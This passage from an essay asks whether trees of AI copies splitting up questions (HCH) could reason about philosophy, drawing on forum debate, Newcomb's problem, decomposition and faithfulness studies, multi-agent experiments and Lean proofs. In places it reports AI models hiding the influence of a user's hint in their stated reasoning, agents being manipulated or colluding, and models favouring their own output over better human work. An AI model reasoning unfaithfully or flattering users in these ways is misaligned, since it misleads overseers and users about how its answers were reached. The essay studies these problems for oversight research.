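Rohin Shah had predicted a very similar result before anyone played, though he was more hopeful about HCH than Wentworth was. For one hard problem, he guessed that a relay would need more than fifty times as long as he would alone, or over 1,500 ten-minute turns. For an easier one, he thought the fifth player might well ignore the first four and work out the answer alone. He later said he would have been significantly more optimistic about thirty-minute turns. Since Shah and Wentworth both found the result unsurprising, it is weak evidence for either view over the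 other.

Another commenter, who had worked on many engineering teams, said that ten people can design a more complex device than any one of them could, and that they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the same material. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, which someone who knew only about the laser would never suggest. A problem with a chip is sometimes best solved by realizing that the customer needs something slightly different. The commenter expected a project to collapse if it replaced the ten people with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time.

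### Copies who want the same thing

Copies of H wouldn't compete for credit and promotion as employees do, which Wei Dai thought might undermine the comparison with companies. Dai said that economists' explanations of why organisations are inefficient all depend on the members having different interests, and that without this assumption most of the inefficiencies would disappear from the theory.

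Wentworth studied the same theories but drew a different lesson. He thinks a major obstacle is credit assignment, or working out which contributions led to a success or failure. People distort this when they want the credit, but it is hard even for people who are completely honest. Most of the startups he worked at had about twenty employees who generally wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

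One commenter's shared house shows how this can happen. Early in the covid pandemic, the housemates spent hours each week negotiating over who could take which risks. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and most of the negotiating stopped. They had already trusted each other, but they had lacked an easy way to know how bad one person's dinner out would be for everybody else.

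Dai replied that such work may be slow and expensive for people, but that HCH has an unlimited supply of free labour. If it takes a thousand hours to find out what somebody would lose by a choice, a thousand copies can spend an hour each. Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but thought Wentworth hadn't explained why shared aims and free labour wouldn't be enough. Dai's reply is good when the missing information is a set of facts that copies can look up separately. It works less well for the laser, where nobody knows to ask about algorithms.

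Wentworth also answered that good intentions don't prevent the wrong messages from being selected. A copy far down the tree might decide that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and report that instead of answering its question. With enough copies, the messages that reach the top will be those that copies are most likely to pass on, whether or not they are true. Shah agreed that this could be a major problem, but knew of no strong evidence from real organisations that it is enough on its own to make teams useless.

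Shah added that a company has to train every employee in its procedures, while a tree that reuses one model only has to work out a procedure once, so the tree could use far more elaborate ones. Wentworth agreed, but said that if so much depended on such procedures, people should already be testing them on humans. He was less impressed by the argument that the tree would be enormous, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

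One programmer guessed, from a handful of projects with up to 100 people, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so a hundred people would do ten times as much as one. If this held for a tree of a billion copies that each work for one day, they would spend about 2.7 million years of labour to do what one person could do in about 87 years. Nobody has data on groups of that size, but even under this pessimistic rule the tree would do far more than a day's thinking.

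A group can also match an individual by giving one member the whole task, as Wentworth himself pointed out. He meant that the success of large companies doesn't show that factoring works, because some employees may be doing very large pieces. But this also makes his requirement less strict, because a tree doesn't have to split a subproblem that a single copy could finish in a day. The tree fails only on problems that can't be split and that no single copy can finish in a day, and Yudkowsky's example was meant to be one of those.

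### A new decision theory

Decision theory, which studies how to choose rationally, shows how both attacks apply to philosophy. The usual rule is to weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would leave the open one. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the average winnings are:

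- closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

So it seems better to leave the open box. But the predictor has already made its choice, and whatever is in the closed box, taking both gives the person $1,000 more. Philosophers disagree about which argument is right, and some have proposed new theories of rational choice in response.

Suppose H knows the usual rule but has never heard of Newcomb's problem, and asks the tree for a better theory. In one way, Yudkowsky's objection is weaker here than it was for Hessian-free optimization, because these arguments don't take months of mathematics to follow. A copy of H could understand both of them within an hour, so H can give it the whole of Newcomb's problem.

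A general theory is harder, because it has to give sensible advice in dozens of puzzling cases, including ones about threats, memory loss and people who know they have exact duplicates. The tree could give each case to a different copy. Because their labour is free and they share the same aims, the copies could examine far more cases than a university department, and none would have a career built on defending one theory. But the best solution to a case may lie somewhere else, as with the laser. For instance, one proposal is that people should choose a general policy in advance instead of choosing each act separately. This changes the answers to many of the cases at once, and a copy that had seen only one case might have little reason to suggest it.

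If a day isn't long enough to see the pattern, the copies could still keep adjusting a formula until it gave acceptable answers in every case they had tried. Nobody would know why it worked. H's values would have shaped the answers in those cases but not necessarily in others, so the formula might recommend carrying out a terrible threat in a situation no copy had looked at.

People can test an optimization method by running it and seeing whether the network makes fewer errors, but decision theory has no score that everyone accepts. Counting the money won in Newcomb's problem takes a side, because people who would take both boxes say that the predictor simply rewards irrational behaviour. Wentworth imagined a society of copies of himself and thought they could do fairly well by forming small teams and offering rewards for solutions. But he expected them to be fairly pessimistic about their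 chances if they couldn't run experiments, and to spend much of their effort on not losing touch with reality.

Christiano's warning about a single unsplittable subproblem also applies. Here the subproblem might be "What makes a choice successful?", since the verdict on every case depends on the answer. One copy can think about that for a day, but philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without settling it. Their disagreement also makes it harder to rely on his expectation that people will converge on good enough answers. He could reply that the philosophers began with different intuitions and that a single person might converge, but agreement among copies of one person is weak evidence that their answer is right. His point about formal knowledge is stronger, because copies could share the work of deriving what a set of axioms implies, though not of deciding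 which axioms to accept.

The strongest reply is to run the experiment. Researchers could recruit people who know some probability but no decision theory, give each of them a day and the notes of those who came before, and see whether the group comes up with a case like Newcomb's and finds both arguments. For comparison, they could give a few similar people several weeks each. They could then ask every member of the group to explain the group's theory and apply it to a new case. If the theory did well but no member could explain it, Yudkowsky's second possibility would have occurred on a small scale.

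## Language models that split up their own questions

An experiment like that with people would take months and give one result. With language models, researchers can repeat it thousands of times and control exactly what each copy reads. Copies of one model are also more like the members of HCH than volunteers are, because they have the same knowledge and habits. But nearly all of this research uses tasks with known answers, so we learn more from it about accuracy than about reflection.

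### From toy problems to scientific papers

In their 2018 experiments on toy problems from computer science, Christiano and colleagues used splitting only to produce training data. They noted that the trained model might solve the problems in a completely different way, perhaps by treating each one as a whole. They considered this freedom important because solving an interesting problem in independent pieces can be much less efficient than thinking about all of it at once.

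By 2023 language models could answer subquestions in plain English. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought used this to answer questions about scientific papers. A developer starts with a crude split, such as finding the relevant section of a paper and then asking what placebo the trial used. They try it on papers where they already know the answer, check the record to see which step failed, and split or reword that step. For example, they might have the model list the experiments in the paper and then ask about each one separately.

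Accuracy on papers that the developers hadn't used for this tuning rose from 25 to 65 per cent for describing placebos, from 53 to 70 per cent for judging whether patients stuck to a treatment, and from 38 to 69 per cent for questions about language-processing research. But the developers always had the correct answers, so they could tell when a step needed fixing. Someone who splits up a question about personal identity may dislike the conclusion without knowing whether any step has failed. Reppert and colleagues also said that splitting up the questions helped mostly because it let the model use long texts better, which later models need less help with.

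Correct subanswers don't guarantee a correct final answer either. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Press and colleagues that a model still got about 40 per cent of questions wrong when it had answered all their subquestions correctly. Having the model write out its reasoning narrowed the gap. In HCH, H combines the subanswers, and a mistake at that step would make the final answer wrong even if every copy below had answered correctly.

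### What separate contexts cost

People often ask a model to reason step by step before answering. Researchers call the written steps a chain of thought, but these steps may not be what produced the answer. For instance, if the user has hinted at an answer, the model may adopt it and write a justification that never mentions the hint. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting the question into smaller ones would make the stated reasoning better reflect how the model reached its answer.

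A model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions. One question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. In the fully split version, the model listed subquestions, answered each in a fresh context without seeing the original question, and then used the subanswers to choose a final answer. In a halfway version, it wrote the same kind of subquestions and answers in one continuous text.

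| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed when researchers added mistakes to the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a bias | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points. It still did better on average than answering at once, which scored 79.7 per cent after the model had seen some worked examples. On elementary science questions, however, splitting did worse than answering at once (85.7 against 88.0 per cent).

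Writing out subquestions accounted for most of the increase in the second row. But only answering them in separate contexts reduced the effect of bias, and the halfway version was more easily swayed than an ordinary chain of thought. The result for separate contexts is encouraging for philosophy. Suppose a user who thinks nobody ever deserves blame asks a model for its opinion. A copy that receives only a subquestion about causes and choices has no information about what the user wants to hear. The user's view can still influence the copy that writes the final answer, which may ignore subanswers that don't fit, though Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected this to be a smaller problem.

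The second row is harder to interpret. A model that changes its answer when its reasoning contains a mistake is clearly using that reasoning, but it is also passing the mistake on. A model that keeps its answer may not be using its reasoning, or it may have detected that something is wrong. Someone who reads the argument about the grains and still believes that 10,000 of them make a heap is right, but would count as unfaithful on this measure. So a method can make a model's reasoning easier to inspect while making the model worse at recovering from errors.

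### Groups of agents

More recent work uses agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out many steps on their own. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 180 set-ups on four benchmarks, with five ways of organising the agents and the same budget for each set-up. Adding agents helped only on tasks that split up well, and could make results much worse on tasks that needed a long sequence of steps and many tools. A formula based on the team, the model and the task explained only about half of the variation in results, so it is still hard to predict whether a team will help.

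A defender of HCH can object to comparing a team with a single agent on equal budgets. Dai argued that HCH has unlimited free labour, so a team that loses to one agent on the same budget might win with a thousand times as much. A bigger budget would answer a complaint about efficiency, but it wouldn't help if the agents lose something each time they hand work over, because a larger team has more handovers.

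According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with a well-defined request and a well-defined reply, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. The original HCH tree needs only the first kind of exchange, which is a point in its favour. But it is much easier to write a well-defined request about a band's members than about what "control" means in a theory of responsibility.

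*你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a detailed digest on the Chinese site Huxiu, describes two of Anthropic's experiments. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and discussed their findings on a shared forum. They found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens (roughly, pieces of words), while agents working independently found 21 using about 6.5 million. About half of the team's flaws were in code that the independent agents had not been asked to search. In the code that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so it was worth running both.

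Looking for objections to a philosophical theory is a similar task, since many copies can look in different places. But in the software experiment, another agent judged whether each reported flaw was new and real, whereas philosophers can agree that an objection is new and still disagree for decades about whether it identifies a real flaw.

The other experiment is closer to what H has to do at the top of a tree. The researchers spread the important facts among several agents, who had to pool them and choose the best option. The best groups were right about 85 per cent of the time, less often than a single agent with all the facts. Making the agents more sceptical led them to suppress correct dissent, while keeping them open-minded made them easier to manipulate. Agents built on the same model also tend to behave alike, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes. If the considerations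 for and against a theory of population ethics are spread over a hundred copies, the group may settle on whatever most of them already believed.

Dai had suggested that most of the problems of organisations come from members wanting different things, while Wentworth thought that coordination was hard even when they wanted the same things. The research gives some support to both. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies found coordination failures largely among agents that shared an objective, as Wentworth would expect. In all four of the paper's own simulated settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, which suggests that conflicting aims do harm too.

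### Fermat's Last Theorem in pieces

Splitting has worked best in formal mathematics. In 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days and the proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after switching to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build it, describes its main idea as a unified tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Work on one branch goes roughly like this:

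1. An agent can't prove a statement T directly, so it looks for two easier statements, A and B, that together imply T.
2. It writes a proof of T that assumes A and B, and Lean checks that proof.
3. The platform lists A and B as unproved. Other agents can prove them or split them further.
4. When no unproved statements are left, T is proved.

An agent that works on A doesn't need to know what T is for, and an agent that uses A doesn't need to read its proof. Proving A is therefore the kind of self-contained subtask that Ought was looking for. If A is false, nobody will be able to prove it, so it will stay on the list. In the obfuscated arguments about physics, by contrast, the false step looked like all the others.

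Small doubts don't build up either. Suppose that people had checked the 29,500 theorems, and that each still had an independent chance of one in 10,000 of containing an error. The chance that all of them were correct would be

0.9999²⁹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Lean leaves practically no doubt about any single step, so a proof with 29,500 steps is about as safe as a proof with ten.

Later in the year, a larger team produced a second proof with less help. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers worked without a researcher to direct them, using general-purpose tools and a shared database instead of Prove2Me. They finished in 28.7 hours, and their proof was one-seventh as long as the first. But they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas from the earlier project.

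The company Axiom Math did the same for a longer proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof over some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, translated the proof into Lean in 24 days. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), Axiom divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the finished proof has 2.05 million declarations (definitions, lemmas and the like). That averages about 5,400 declarations per task, so the tasks were much larger than the ten-minute turns in Ought's relay.

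The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. In the most serious case, a 1986 proof of an important theorem relied on a claim that has a counterexample. Specialists had accepted the classification for years without noticing the error. The classification still held, because there was another way to prove the part that failed. A philosophical theory could also be true even if one of the standard arguments for it contains a false step. But philosophers who find such a step have no equally clear way to show that they have repaired the argument.

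Both projects are strong evidence that a group can complete an enormous piece of reasoning without any member working through all of it. They also partly answer Yudkowsky's worry about procedures that nobody understands. Lean would reject a false proof whatever the agents were trying to achieve, so nobody has to trust them about the mathematics.

The evidence is weaker that a group of agents can plan its own approach to a new problem. The agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem followed a published version of Andrew Wiles's proof, and the plan for the classification came from decades of papers and books. Mathematicians had already decided how to split up both problems. Anthropic says that the new part was the verification, and contrasts this with recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. Axiom's project did produce a new theorem to fill the gap from 1986,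 but Huxiu reports that two group theorists took part in the repair.

### What Lean could do for an argument about free will

Lean shows that a statement follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to check that it is the intended statement. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement takes one line of arithmetic. A program confirmed that the agents' version matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. Even if an agent had defined some advanced concept oddly partway through, the result would still have been a valid proof of that statement.

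In philosophy, the disputed concept is often part of the conclusion. For example, some philosophers argue that nobody acts freely if earlier causes determine everything, because then nobody could have done otherwise. Lean could quickly confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but philosophers already agree that it does. They disagree about whether the premises are true and what "could have done otherwise" means, and a formal version would have to assume the premises as axioms and set the phrase's meaning by definition.

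A checker would still catch a copy that used the phrase in different senses in the two premises, provided that whoever translated the argument had given each sense its own symbol. It could also show exactly which assumptions a long argument depends on. H would then have a short list of premises to think about, but the checker would not help H decide whether to accept them.

### Work without a checker

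Models are less reliable on work that a program can't grade. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two scored 65 per cent on average. They point out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, which is one reason models can do well on them and still disappoint at work.

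The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

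Epoch didn't compare split tasks with whole ones, so these results don't show that splitting would have failed. Splitting might have helped with some of the faults. For example, if a model relies on its first attempt, a tree can use ten copies to make separate attempts. A model's preference for its own work is more worrying, because in a tree of copies the same model writes the answers and judges them. One copy might reject a better argument from outside, and all the others might agree.

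None of the experiments described here used philosophical questions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' test of bias would be easy to adapt, because it can work without an answer key. Researchers could ask a model whether Huemer's world Z, with a huge population of barely happy people, is better than his world A, with a small population of very happy people. Half of the prompts would suggest that the user hopes for a yes, and the other half a no. The researchers could then measure how much this suggestion changes the answers when the model reasons in one context and when separate copies judge the premises. A smaller change with separate copies would show that splitting protects against flattery, though the model could still be consistently wrong.

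### Whether workers still need to be short-lived

Ought wanted short tasks because researchers could record enough people doing them to train a model. Developers have since trained models to reason at length by letting them write long chains of thought and rewarding the ones that lead to correct answers, so nobody has to demonstrate the reasoning first. This largely removes the original reason for using short-lived workers when someone can score the final answer.

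Philosophy has no such scores. Developers could reward the essays that readers find most convincing, but then the model might just learn to be convincing. Reppert and colleagues warned in 2023 that feedback on results alone can produce work that looks good, and may even look systematic, but is worse in the ways that are hardest to measure. They also expected that without better tools for supervising each step, training on results would eventually perform better. Models may carry good habits over from mathematics to philosophy, but we can't infer how well from their success in mathematics.

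Even long-running models have some of the problems of short-lived ones. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. When the window fills up, the model has usually summarised its work so far and continued from the summary. In its description of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that each summary could leave out details such as why a particular fix had failed. Astra can instead keep notes across windows and search earlier windows. This is very close to what the players in Ought's relay needed. It means that a model working for days is partly a series of shorter runs connected by unusually good notes.

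Within one context window, though, everything a model has read affects what it writes next, so after a long investigation of free will it may treat a familiar example quite differently than a fresh copy would. This partly substitutes for Dai's hidden state, but it has the same drawback, since an early mistake or a hint from the user can affect everything that follows. A fresh copy avoids that problem, which is still a good reason to start some copies from nothing.

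That reason requires workers to be separate, but they don't have to be short-lived. Ten copies could each spend a week on a whole problem without seeing the others' work, and H could compare their conclusions. Each copy would have time to notice that the question was badly posed or that a conclusion gave reason to doubt its premises. Their agreement would still be weak evidence because they share a model, but they wouldn't have reached it by copying each other.

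Splitting up a question also helps people with limited time supervise the work. H can't read a million words of reasoning about personal identity, and may miss the important sentence in a summary, but can check a short, self-contained subquestion. This benefit depends on keeping the tree. A model trained on the tree's answers may reach them in some other way. To inspect its reasoning, H would then have to get it to split the question up again, and find out whether the steps it wrote were the ones it had used.
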